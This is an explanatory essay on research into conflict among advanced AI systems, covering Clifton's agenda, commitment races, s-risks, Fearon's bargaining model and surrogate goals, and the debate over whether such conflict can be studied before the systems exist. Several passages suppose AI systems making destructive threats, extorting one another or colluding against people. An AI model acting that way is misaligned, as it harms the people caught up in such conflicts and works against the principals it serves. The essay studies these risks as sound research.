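# The Objection That Conflict Among Advanced AI Systems Could Be Studied Only in Theory

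## What the objection claimed

Research on conflict among AI systems examines what could go wrong when several powerful systems with different goals have to deal with one another. They might fight, extort one another or commit themselves to incompatible demands. The field draws on game theory, the study of war and diplomacy, and machine learning, and it took shape in the late 2010s among people worried about the long-run effects of AI. For years, no AI system could negotiate a settlement or make a threat that a government had reason to fear. Researchers had nothing to examine directly, so the early work was mostly definitions, small mathematical games and lists of open questions.

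The objection was that if no suitable system existed to experiment on, researchers could study conflict among advanced AI systems only in theory, and critics could call the theory speculation. Around 2020, then, it was unsettled whether such systems could come into conflict at all, and whether anyone could learn about such conflict before the systems existed.

Clifton (2020) wrote the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on worst-case outcomes from advanced AI and still counts the agenda as an influence on its priorities. Clifton thought conflict could arise even if the machines were neither hostile nor very general, and that catastrophic failures of cooperation could also happen among people using narrow but powerful AI tools.

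### The vocabulary

The agenda concerns *transformative AI*, which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky, who was then setting priorities for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added more detailed tests. A system could qualify by doing, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or by serving as a surveillance tool of sufficient reach. Both tests depend on a system's effects, not on how it works. Experimenters therefore cannot build a small transformative AI in the laboratory, since a system without those effects does not qualify.

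A *bargaining failure* is an outcome that is worse for every party than an agreement they could have reached. The standard example is two countries that fight over a province. Suppose the province is worth 100 to each country, they are equally likely to win, and each loses 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting then gives each an expected 30, while a coin toss for the province would give each an expected 50.

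A *threat* is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other gives something up, as when a ransomware gang locks a hospital's files and demands payment. Clifton points out that carrying out a threat is wasteful, as war is. The threatener uses resources to do the damage and risks retaliation or prosecution, and the victim is worse off too. If the two sides could have settled, any carried-out threat is therefore a bargaining failure.

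Threats and promises work only if the other side believes them. A *credible commitment* is one that others have reason to believe will hold. For example, a signed contract that a court will enforce lets a buyer pay before the goods arrive. Threats can be hard to make credible because, once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off and can't change the refusal. A victim who foresees this may refuse. Threateners can get around the problem by building a reputation for following through, or by arranging matters beforehand so that they can't back down.

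A *social dilemma* is a game in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, yet each player may have reason not to. In an arms race, both states arm, although both would be safer and richer if neither did. Clifton defines the two-player case using four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and at least one of T − R (which Clifton calls greed) and P − S (fear) is positive. In Clifton's Prisoner's Dilemma, R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3, so greed and fear are both 1. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up with −2 when they could have had −1.

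Chicken, another of Clifton's examples, has greed without fear. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0; if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1; if neither swerves, both get −10. A driver who is certain the other will not swerve does best to swerve, so each driver gains by being the first to commit to driving on. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gets 1 if the other then swerves, but if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, both get −10. This can lead to a *commitment race*, in which each party gains by binding itself first, so several may bind themselves to incompatible demands. In *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post labelled "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI systems might face this pressure.

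The last term explains why a group concerned with suffering came to study bargaining. An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a scale that is large relative to all expected future suffering. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, first set the threshold differently, at severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond everything that has happened on Earth. He compared this to factory farming, which he judged roughly as severe but smaller in scope. He named several routes to suffering on that scale. People might create sentient software that cannot report its pain, or an indifferent AI might cause suffering as a by-product of some other goal. Conflict was another route, because agents that compete for the same resources can do terrible things to one another even when all of them would rather avoid suffering. Daniel noted that most wars do not come from evil intent either.

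### What would set machines apart

A sceptic might ask what AI adds to conflict, since people already race, threaten and go to war. Clifton answered that machine intelligence might change agents' ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or build successor agents, and to model other agents.

The usual ways people commit themselves are weak. A kidnapper cannot sign an enforceable contract to kill a hostage, and few people can bind themselves for life by an act of will. An AI system, in Kokotajlo's phrase, could "just alter the code", and other systems that could inspect the altered code would have strong reason to believe the commitment. Clifton was more cautious. Machines lack the involuntary signs of intent that evolution gave people, such as visible anger, so he noted that some commitments might become harder to make believable. Transparency can help a country catch a rival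 building a doomsday device, but it can also encourage commitments, since a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it go.

Self-modification matters because it lets an agent commit to its future conduct before it knows whom it will meet. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would allow, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are two mathematical rules for dividing gains, and they can give different answers to the same problem. Years later the systems meet, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up in all-out war. Neither set out to exploit anybody, but both settled their rules too early, before learning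 about each other.

The third capacity is less obviously worrying, since understanding another party usually helps. Kokotajlo's argument concerns consequentialists, his term for agents that choose only by expected results and give no weight to how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in. It will also give in to a believable threat, unless its reputation matters enough to stop it, because resisting would not undo the threat. The better it models its rivals, the sooner it learns what they have committed to and has to adapt to them. It can avoid that only by committing first, which pushes it to act while it still knows little. A reader can fairly doubt that capable systems would fall into such an obvious trap. Kokotajlo replied that they would weigh haste against further thought, and that competition would lead them to choose haste. He conceded that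 he was not certain the problem was big.

### Four claims in one

The worry, then, was about agents with unusual powers to bind themselves, rewrite themselves and read one another. The objection that such conflict lay beyond the reach of experiment contains four separate claims:

1. No existing system had these capacities.
2. Results from simpler systems would not carry over to the advanced ones.
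3. Nobody can correct a theory that nobody can test.
4. Money and talent should therefore go elsewhere, or wait.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply that researchers could study the subject only in theory. The theorists themselves could have agreed with this, since it only describes the situation. Claim 3 adds a complaint about the quality of their work, and claim 4 is advice based on that complaint.

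In 2020, Claim 1 was well supported for the three capacities in full, but less so for parts of them. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a survey written largely at the AI laboratory DeepMind, observed that the celebrated successes of the preceding years came in two-player contests such as chess, Go, StarCraft II and two-player poker. In those games one side's gain is the other side's loss, so no deal could make both players better off and a bargaining failure cannot occur. They also counted citations, using keywords as a rough guide to subject. About 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent work cited by machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers concerned pure conflict, against 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. The count measures what researchers paid attention to, not what their systems could do. Parts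 of the capacities did exist. Clifton lists a training method in which one learning agent has access to the numbers that determine the other's behaviour, a narrow form of modelling that the experimenters supplied by hand.

Clifton partly conceded claim 2, agreeing that transformative systems would probably have quite different architectures from existing ones, but gave two reasons why experiments might still be worth running. Some features of present-day deep learning might persist, which would make the results directly relevant. Even if they didn't, the experiments would lay groundwork for later study. Only the first reason contradicts claim 2, since someone who fully accepts the claim can still believe that experiments lay groundwork. Historical cases of extortion, such as ransomware and hostage-taking, raised the same difficulty. Clifton called it unclear how much they could teach about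 AI systems, except where people remain part of the decision. Dafoe and colleagues gave an example of results failing to transfer. Self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, who inch forward at junctions. Results from toy games seem even less likely to carry over to transformative systems.

Claim 3 is plausible, and the Cold War gives it some support. Clifton warned that naive use of idealised models of rationality could do more harm than good, and cited an argument that some of the formal strategy of that period had done so. But theories can also be corrected without testing. For example, Clifton's payoffs for Chicken contain a small error. They fail the agenda's third condition for a social dilemma, which requires 2R to be greater than T + S, because both equal zero. Arithmetic is enough to find the error, and a slightly different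 payoff fixes it. Logic can expose a contradiction or a missing assumption, but it cannot show whether real agents would behave as the model assumes, so claim 3 still applies to that question.

Claim 4 had a familiar precedent in the wider debate about AI risk. Karnofsky quotes the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who likened work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng was talking about AI risk in general, not bargaining, but the reasoning is the same, that nobody can work productively on a problem that is too distant. Dafoe and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about timing: "All else equal, earlier is better in cooperation research." Their reason was that cooperation rests on inherited norms, protocols and institutions, and a society that deploys many AI systems may lock in bad ones by accident. That argument does not depend on whether anyone can yet experiment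 on the advanced systems.

Each claim can be true while the other three are false. Claim 1 would be the only true one if no system with the three capacities existed in 2020 but simple learning agents bargained much as advanced ones would. Researchers could then have run useful experiments and used them to correct their theory, as engineers load scale models of bridges that nobody has built, and the money would have been well spent. Claim 2 alone would be true if capable systems arrived and behaved nothing like the earlier toy agents, since researchers would discard the toy results and experiment on the new systems. Claim 3 is a general thesis about science, and a person can accept it while thinking that the theory of AI conflict can be tested on existing systems. A funder can accept only claim 4 and put the money elsewhere, because some other danger looks likelier or easier to reduce, or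 because the research might backfire. Clifton raised that last possibility, since a better understanding of credible commitment could make threats more common and more effective.

In 2017, Daniel gave his talk on s-risks in Boston, and Joel Leibo and colleagues published games for learning agents that Clifton later took up. Kokotajlo posted his argument about commitment races in August 2019, and Clifton's agenda followed in January 2020. Dafoe and colleagues, whose first draft also dates from August 2019, announced a workshop in September 2020 and released their survey that December. They used the name Cooperative AI, which a dedicated foundation later adopted. The post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* came out on 14 September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

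## Who made the objection, and how it was answered

The objection seems to have no founding text, and no known critic put all four claims together between 2017 and 2022. The surviving record consists of a few comments on web forums, some concessions by the researchers the objection would have targeted, and replies to unnamed critics. Several of the statements that sound most like the objection are about something else, usually priorities.

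### A verdict in a newsletter

The closest match to this objection is a comment by Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of AI safety research. The Center on Long-Term Risk began posting its agenda in instalments on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate about AI risk, in December 2019, a month before the full version appeared. Shah's comment, posted under the preface, contained the newsletter's summary and two opinions, one by the summary's writer and one his own.

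The summary's writer, who signed as Flo, worried more about AI systems that meet conditions unlike their training and resist correction. Flo was still excited about the focus on cooperation, and reported without objection that researchers could test one of the agenda's ideas on contemporary systems.

Shah thought the agenda made sense for people who think s-risks matter far more than extinction, because he saw conflict and carried-out threats as the most plausible routes to suffering on that scale. For people with other ethical views, he expected other safety research to do more good. He thought an AI that does not care about people was a more likely danger and "more amenable to technical safety approaches".

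That phrase supports only claim 4, that money and talent should go elsewhere. Shah was comparing two problems and thought one would be easier to make progress on. He may have had in mind that getting a single system to do what its operator wants is a fairly well-defined technical task, while conflict among many systems involves many intertwined technical and political problems. He did not say that existing systems were too weak to learn from, or that nobody could correct the theory. The first half of his opinion counts against that reading, since recommending an agenda to anyone, whatever their ethics, makes little sense if nobody can make progress on it.

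Another reader replied that parts of the agenda also mattered for Shah's preferred problem. Much safety research at the time assumed a human in the loop, as in schemes where people judge a debate between AI systems. For such schemes, it helps to know when people come to believe an artificial agent's commitments. The reader was arguing for relevance, but the point also bears on testability, because an experimenter in 2019 could have studied that question with volunteers playing against a simple program.

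Shah still would not recommend working on those parts, which he thought "decidedly less impactful than other options". But he accepted that he had made the agenda sound useless except for s-risks, which he did not believe, and he rewrote the paragraph. In the new version he compared the agenda only with other technical safety research, which he said could target the uncaring AI more directly. He added that the agenda might be "quite important for strategy research", though he was far from an expert there. He kept the phrase about technical approaches.

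### What the agenda conceded

Clifton wrote that "much of our agenda consists of theoretical research" and asked whether and how such research would translate into the governance of transformative AI. The worry is that even a sound theory might never reach the people who make decisions.

Clifton gave two reasons for experimenting even though AI architectures would probably change, and they are not equally strong. One is that experiments lay groundwork, which is hard to refute because almost any experiment lays some, but this does not help researchers choose which experiments to run. The other is the hope that features of deep learning would persist, a bet on the course of technology that nobody could check in 2020.

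Clifton also conceded that game theory's usual assumption, that each player is rational and ranks outcomes consistently, might not hold. Systems that come out of a long process of trial and selection might instead run on many rules of thumb, and so might systems that include people. A critic could use this against the theoretical half of the agenda, but it is a good argument for the experimental half, because researchers who can't assume that the agents are rational have more reason to train some and watch how they behave.

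The agenda lists things to watch for. One is whether agents that train together come to bargain as people do, for example by giving up some of their own gains to punish those who treat them unfairly. Another is how fast cooperation declines as agents see less of what the others are doing. A third is whether adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make a system misbehave, would reveal a tendency to make destructive threats.

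Clifton's most developed proposal was for two learning agents that could bargain before they played. The agents, or the people in charge of them, simulate strategies the agents might use and agree on a welfare function, a formula that scores a pair of strategies by how well both sides do. Each agent then plays its part in the best-scoring pair and watches for cheating. It can compare the other's moves with the agreed strategy, check whether its own rewards have fallen below what it should expect, or use a trained model to estimate whether the other is still cooperating. If it detects cheating, it switches to a punishment strategy.

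The choice of formula can change which strategies the agents should play. Suppose each agent would get 1 without a deal. One pair of strategies gives them 8 and 2, and another gives them 4 each. A utilitarian formula adds the payoffs and picks the first pair, by 10 to 8. The Nash formula multiplies the two sides' gains over having no deal and picks the second, by 9 to 7. If the agents never settled which formula to use, each would see the other's cooperation as cheating and punish it. Kokotajlo's war between two systems with different ideas of bullying is the same kind of disaster, but this version was small enough to run on a computer in 2020.

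Evidence had already gone against one strategy that theory favoured, in which an agent threatens to answer a single defection by doing its worst to the other side for ever. Two agents that both adopt this strategy are in a stable equilibrium if every defection is visible. But Clifton called it an extremely dangerous way to promote cooperation, and pointed out that it does poorly in empirical studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. So claim 3, that nobody can correct a theory that nobody can test, was already too strong for this part of the theory, although those studies did not involve anything like advanced AI.

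Clifton acknowledged that the existing methods had a serious gap. They covered only two players and assumed that neither had private information. Clifton thought private information was one of the two most likely reasons why rational parties go to war. The other was that they cannot credibly commit to a settlement. Several methods also assumed that agents could efficiently inspect one another's workings, and how they would do so in practice was an open question. In early 2020, an experimenter could therefore use these tools to study learning agents in a social dilemma, but not yet the situation that worried theorists most.

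### Experiments that expire

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 technical research directions and asked how each might help humanity survive. They conceded that present-day systems were too limited to pose existential risks, and that thinking about future global catastrophes from AI "involves a great deal of speculation". They concentrated on human extinction partly because it was more concrete. In the preface they suggested that lurid media coverage, drawing on science fiction, had put some academics off the subject. This is second-hand evidence that critics found the subject speculative, but the criticism was of existential risk from AI in general, and Critch and Krueger named nobody who made it.

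They treated claim 2, that results would not carry over, as a research problem. Some safety techniques that work on present systems will work on stronger ones and others won't, so researchers should try to find out which. They also saw that guessing wrong about this could do harm, because a technique that works now and fails later gives people a false sense of security. A misleading experiment may be worse than none, which is a stronger point than the usual complaint that toy results are uninformative.

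For multi-agent work, Critch and Krueger suggested repeatedly studying social dilemmas, using whichever approach to building AI led the field at the time, and classifying the behaviours that emerged. Results from 2020 would only have to help researchers understand the systems of the next few years, when they would run the experiments again, and would not have to hold for transformative AI. The programme would fail if capabilities jumped suddenly, because the latest experiments would then describe systems far weaker than the ones that mattered.

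Five months later, one of the two authors appeared to take a less favorable view. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated the helpfulness of ten fields out of 10, giving multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 and agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, 3. These were the two fields on the list closest to experimental and theoretical research on AI conflict, respectively. Someone who saw only the scores might think Critch was making the objection.

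Critch's reasons for the scores were quite different. He was scoring the effect of a typical contribution, including what companies and others with no interest in safety would do with it. He thought the multi-agent projects most likely to help were those getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of AI systems. But machines that cooperate well might also collude against people. Agent foundations got a low score for a similar reason, since people could misuse an understanding of agents as easily as use it well. As for a shortage of things to experiment on, he expected the neglect score for multi-agent reinforcement learning to fall from 4 in 2020 to 0 in 2030, which means he thought other people would do the work anyway.

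His post drew the fullest public argument of the period about whether multi-agent risks deserved technical research. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted parts of the case. He argued that if researchers learned to make one system serve one person, companies and governments could use the same methods, and AI systems acting for individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He asked which of the remaining risks technical research could reduce. He thought improving institutions was one of the best things anyone could do, but that such work "will most likely not look like AI research" and that computer scientists were probably not the best people for it. As in claim 4, he was advising people to put their effort elsewhere, because he thought the remaining problems were mostly political.

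Sammy Martin, who was working on learning algorithms in repeated votes, defended the experiments. He wrote that if the behaviour of current learning agents in social dilemmas pointed to a general result, and that result implied that later systems were unusually likely to coordinate in some damaging way, a new regulation might prevent it. He thought it premature to say, before anyone had seen such results, that AI would need only the ordinary improvements in governance. Christiano agreed that this would be premature, and he did not raise the objection that we could learn nothing about strong agents from results with weak ones. He also remarked on how far Critch had ranked multi-agent reinforcement learning below computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and said he would have ordered the fields differently.

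Martin thought very little work of this kind existed. He mentioned a new OpenAI paper, some earlier work and two papers on voting, and called that "more or less it". Clifton's agenda had cited five papers on social dilemmas among deep learning agents from 2017 and 2018 alone. If someone doing neighbouring research could miss most of them, outsiders probably did too, which may have helped make the subject look more theoretical than it was.

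Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, came closest to reporting the objection. She said the right priorities depended partly on whether progress on aligning AI with society as a whole was possible before some milestone in aligning single systems. If it was not, she said, researchers should concentrate on single systems for now. She compared this to the argument some people had made against working on alignment at all until capabilities had advanced further. She did not name them, and their argument was about alignment in general. Still, her comment is evidence that some people were making a version of the argument that researchers should wait until there is something to work on.

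### Doubts about ethics and likelihood

Some people who doubted the value of research on AI conflict did not object to its methods. The simplest such doubt is ethical. Someone who thinks it a mistake to prioritize preventing suffering so far above other goods will see less reason to fund a group that exists to prevent s-risks. Shah, for example, explicitly recommended the agenda under one ethical view and not under others. But a person's view of suffering does not affect whether an experiment on bargaining agents is informative.

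A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface asked whether caring about s-risks led to different technical goals, since the agenda's headings did not suggest that it did. The reply was that this concern changed priorities within AI safety, but that the agenda favoured research directions that people without the concern would also find valuable. The reply also mentioned that the concern could make researchers more alert to a "near miss", in which an attempt to align AI with human values almost succeeds and produces something very bad.

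Part of the ethical disagreement was about a definition, because the preface first used a threshold like Daniel's. One reader pointed out that a civilisation spread across galaxies could pass that threshold by spending 0.01 per cent of its resources on simulations that contained suffering, such as very realistic games. Shah replied that he had meant cases of widespread optimisation for suffering. The Center switched to the relative definition in the same thread.

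A second doubt is that conflict is less likely than an AI that pursues the wrong goal. Shah returned to this in November 2020, in a comment on Critch's post. He estimated a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from systems that do not try to do what people want, if nobody concerned with the long-term future intervened. He was "a lot more optimistic" than Critch that governance would cope with the other risks by default. Critch disagreed in a later comment, saying that the largest share of his probability of existential failure came from problems other than single systems having the wrong objectives.

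Torges (2021) argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that catastrophic bargaining failure was a distinct existential risk that aligning AI systems would not sufficiently address. For example, two countries fighting over a province could each have an AI adviser that served it loyally and still fail to reach a deal.

This dispute was about probabilities, and neither side relied on experiments. Christiano thought most of what was unusual in Critch's post came from unusual estimates of how large various risks were. He wrote that it would take an argument about their relative size to change his mind.

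### Leaving it to later AI

The remaining doubt is that if machines will soon be better than people at game theory, people could leave the game theory to them. This doubt is harder to dismiss, because a person can hold it while agreeing that conflict among AI systems is both likely and terrible.

Critch and Krueger described a milder version, which they called the "optimistic view", again without saying who held it. It holds that once powerful systems reliably serve their owners, people and institutions will manage the rest by non-technical means, so the research can wait. They gave examples that support it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and internet engineers run the network's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy.

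They contrasted this view with the First World War, in which commanders did not understand how their weapons had changed, and the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms. They also asked readers to imagine that in ten years half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. They declined to predict which view was right, and recommended thinking in technical detail about systems with many owners before the world became unstable enough to need the answers.

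That is sensible advice for someone who thinks the work can be done early, but it gives no reason to think so. The flash crash is a better reply to a critic who doubts it, because automated systems with different owners had already interacted in ways that nobody planned and had left records for researchers to study. However, the crash involved no threats or binding commitments, so researchers can learn little from it about the bargaining problems.

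A bolder version came after the period in question. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post, argued that artificial superintelligences (ASI), meaning AI systems far beyond human ability, would be under no pressure to commit in haste. Each could take its time, as long as it settled its own commitment before looking at the other's. Each would choose a moderate demand and a moderate penalty for demands that clashed with it.

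The post illustrates this with a pie. If both sides demand 49 per cent, there is no clash. If both demand 51, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49, and then a further half point for every point by which its own share has fallen short of 51. Those losses trigger more losses until each side has 47. Bigger mistakes lead to much larger losses. Under the same rule, two sides that each demand 60 per cent end up with 20, and two that each demand two-thirds end up with nothing. The proposal therefore depends on both sides guessing well, and the author's reason for expecting this was that superintelligent beings are not stupid.

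On 13 April 2025 the author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. Three days later, while answering a commenter, the author found a "potentially fatal flaw". A side choosing its commitment has reason to add an exception under which it gives way to any opponent that bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless because it cannot have encouraged such an opponent, but if others add it, blind stubbornness is rewarded again, and so is racing to commit. The author still thought the penalties could stop a small clash from turning into a disaster. Argument alone was enough to find the flaw, as it was with the slip in Clifton's payoffs for Chicken.

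Some of the work can probably wait for more capable AI systems, but there are reasons not to leave all of it until then. An early general system could be skilled at other tasks and still handle commitment problems badly, because they are subtle and may be unlike anything it met in training. Kosoy thought it possible that any sufficiently capable AI would be good at coordination automatically, "but it's not guaranteed". There may also be no single correct theory of rational choice for the systems to converge on, or they may not converge on it in time. Developers could easily tell their systems to consult people before making any irrevocable commitment, but this helps only if those people know something about the subject.

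People will also make decisions before the clever systems arrive. For example, developers might train early systems to insist on a fair split and assume that this is enough, which would be a mistake if Kokotajlo was right. Later systems might inherit that choice. To decide how cautiously to deploy even a well-behaved system, developers need to estimate how often bargaining would fail without special measures. Some cooperative commitments are useless unless others can verify them, and the tools to do so may take years to build.

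In the debate over Critch's ranking, a commenter called William_S thought people might need a theoretical understanding and passable solutions before AI could help with the research, and would want to have done some of the research themselves so that they could check the AI's answers. On regulation, Critch argued that a company can plausibly call a public demand impossible to meet if the technique it needs is ten years of research away, but that this is much harder to say if the technique is one year away.

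## What theory could establish without experiments

Political scientists and game theorists developed most of the theory behind Clifton's agenda with people and states in mind, and some of it was decades old by 2020. Its main results are proofs, so checking them requires no experiments. The four models that bear most directly on conflict among AI systems are simple enough to work through with small numbers. Doing so also shows which quantity each model leaves unspecified.

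### Bargaining when one side has a secret

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states would ever fight, since war destroys part of what both sides want. He proved that some deal is always better for both sides than war if three assumptions hold: there is one true probability that A would beat B, even if the two sides disagree about it; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the two sides can divide the stakes in any proportion. Suppose A would win with probability *p*, and A and B would lose the shares *a* and *b* of the prize by fighting. A then prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and B would rather give A any share below *p* + *b* than fight. Both losses are positive, so there are always shares that both sides prefer to war. Fearon called these the bargaining range.

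The third assumption looks the weakest, since some things, such as a throne, can't be shared. Fearon thought states could usually get round this by adding money, linking the dispute to other issues or drawing lots. He noted that Mafia dons had apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Clifton described a version that might suit machines. If two countries trust the same simulator of their war, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the territory instead of fighting, though the loser would still have to honour the result.

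Fearon's main explanation for war was that each side knows things the other does not and has reason to lie about them. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6 at a cost of 10, so fighting is worth 50 to A. B's cost is either 5 or 25, and only B knows which. Fighting is worth 35 to B if its cost is low and 15 if it is high. A thinks the two costs are equally likely and can make one final demand.

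A can sensibly demand either 65, which B always accepts, or 85, which only a high-cost B accepts. A low-cost B responds to a demand of 85 by fighting, which leaves A with 50. Demanding 85 therefore brings A 67.5 on average, so a rational A does so and accepts a one-half chance of war. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a state that offers more is more likely to avoid war but keeps less for itself. Neither side has miscalculated, yet if war comes, A ends up with 50 and B with 35, and any deal that gave A between 50 and 65 would have been better for both.

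B can't prevent this by announcing its cost. If A believed the announcement, a high-cost B could claim to be a low-cost one and keep 35 instead of 15. Both kinds of B would therefore make the same claim, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proved this for announcements that cost nothing, and argued that only costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are informative. In this example even a costly signal would fail, because a low-cost B gets 35 whether it fights or accepts A's demand for 65, so it has no reason to send one. This result depends on A making the final demand, and other bargaining procedures could change it.

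Fearon found the same pattern in July 1914. Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had already discounted such warnings. One of them had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

In the worked example, A and both kinds of B would rather have a fixed 60–40 split than fight, but sometimes no such settlement exists. Clifton cites a theorem by Fey and Ramsay (2011) that two sides, each with private information about its military strength, can be sure of avoiding war only if its costs are large enough. For example, suppose each side is secretly strong or weak with equal probability, a strong side beats a weak one nine times in ten, and equals have even chances. A strong side then expects to win 70 per cent of the time. If war costs each side 10, a strong side will not accept less than 60 out of 100. Since a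 weak side can always pretend to be strong, a settlement would have to give both sides 60, which is impossible. If war costs each side 20, an even split satisfies everybody.

These results hold for any parties that fit the assumptions, including machines. But they do not establish how likely B is to be a high-cost opponent. A does better by demanding 85 if that probability is above 3/7 (about 43 per cent) and 65 if it is below. The risk of war jumps from zero to about 57 per cent when A's belief passes that point, so a small error in the belief near it can greatly change the risk.

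Experience may not correct the error. If A has always demanded 65, both kinds of B would always have accepted, so the record doesn't show which kind A faces. To find out, A would have to make the demand that risks war. Clifton discusses this kind of problem, where several models of another agent fit the evidence, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. For example, one side may take a nuclear threat for a bluff when the other is serious.

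A single war would not be enough to test the theory either. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example, B's cost plays the role of the coin toss. Researchers would need many bargaining encounters, and in 2020 there were none between advanced AI systems.

### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* makes its argument without equations, but the argument can be formalized using the agenda's game of Chicken. A driver who swerves alone loses 1, which the other gains, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. If neither can commit in advance, one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) has each driver going straight one time in ten. They then crash one time in a hundred, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1.

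Now suppose that each driver can lock the steering wheel, and that a driver who sees the other's wheel locked will swerve. If both race to lock first, there is a probability *s* that both lock before either notices. Otherwise one of them, chosen at random, locks first. Racing against another racer is worth −10*s* on average, because the gains and losses from coming first or second cancel out. Waiting while the other races is worth −1, so racing is better if *s* is below 0.1. Racing is also better if the other driver waits, since it then guarantees a payoff of 1.

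If *s* is below 0.1, then, each driver should race whatever the other does. Both therefore expect −10*s*, although they would get 0 if both swerved, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *s* is above 0.1, the decision whether to race is itself a game of Chicken, in which each driver wants to race only if the other will not.

The race can leave both drivers better off. The two payoffs add up to zero unless the cars crash, so each driver expects −10 times the probability of a crash. If the drivers would otherwise have randomised and crashed one time in a hundred, both do better in a race with *s* below 0.01, since it settles quickly who will give way. The race does harm when *s* is large enough to cause more crashes than randomising would but too small to deter anyone from racing. A worse crash would deter racing at a smaller *s*. If a crash were worth −1,000 instead of −10, racing would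 be the better choice only for *s* below 0.001.

Nobody in 2020 knew what *s* would be for advanced AI systems. It is especially hard to estimate because Kokotajlo defined coming first by the order in which agents learn about one another, not by the order on a clock. Two systems built in different countries might commit years apart without knowing about each other, which counts here as committing at the same time. If systems commit early in their development and meet late, *s* could be close to 1.

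Better reasoning would not necessarily remove the race, although some people expect it to. In the calculation, drivers who are merely better at working out their own best choice still race when *s* is below 0.1. Agents who knew that they reasoned alike could do better by treating the decision as a joint one and both waiting. Kokotajlo considered the reply that any system foolish enough to commit in haste would also fall for other foolish arguments, and so would be harmless. He hoped this was true but would not count on it.

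An agent can also make greedy demands unprofitable without refusing all of them. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 dollars, and one thinks 5 is fair but the other demands 6. If the first agent accepts such demands slightly less than five times in six, the other averages slightly less than 5 and would have done better to ask for 5. Committing to the demand early doesn't help the other agent, because the first agent's policy already includes the refusals.

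This policy works well against opponents who adjust to it. But an opponent who sincerely believes that 6 is fair may keep asking for it, and the two then lose the 10 dollars about one time in six. That is much better than Kokotajlo's all-out war, but still wasteful. An opponent could also bind itself to punish any agent that refuses 6, in the hope of changing the policy. The policy is good if most opponents respond to incentives, but nobody can derive from the definition of rationality how many do.

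Clifton suggested that each agent commit to carry out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular split, rather than whenever the other side refuses to give up the whole prize. Each agent would prefer this to the original game as long as the split gave it more than its expected payoff from an uncoordinated contest, which is −0.1 in the example. Many splits meet this condition, so the agents still need a rule for choosing one. If they use the same rule, nobody has to carry out a threat. Clifton acknowledged that the scheme is brittle, because it fails if the agents use different rules or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently.

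Kokotajlo later added a note that his argument had "stood the test of time". That is partly right. The arithmetic shows that sensible agents can race into a collision, but not that they will, which depends on *s* and on how the agents reason about one another.

### Threats against a decoy

Clifton's third model concerns threats and includes a remedy that Tobias Baumann had proposed in 2017. A *surrogate goal* is a goal an agent adopts so that others threaten that goal instead of what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, values. For example, a system that negotiates for a hospital might treat the deletion of one meaningless file as if it were as bad as the loss of every patient's records. If the meaningless file is slightly easier to attack, a rational extortionist will threaten that file. The hospital still pays if the system gives in, but if the system refuses, the extortionist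 deletes a file that nobody needs.

Clifton's payoffs, with the target's first and the threatener's second, are as follows.

| What happens | Without a surrogate goal | With a surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener goes ahead | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |

If the threatener always makes a threat and the target refuses one time in ten, the target's expected payoff is −5.5 without a surrogate goal (0.9 × −5 + 0.1 × −10) and −4.5 with one. The threatener's expected payoff also rises slightly, from 4.3 to 4.31, so it has no reason to object.

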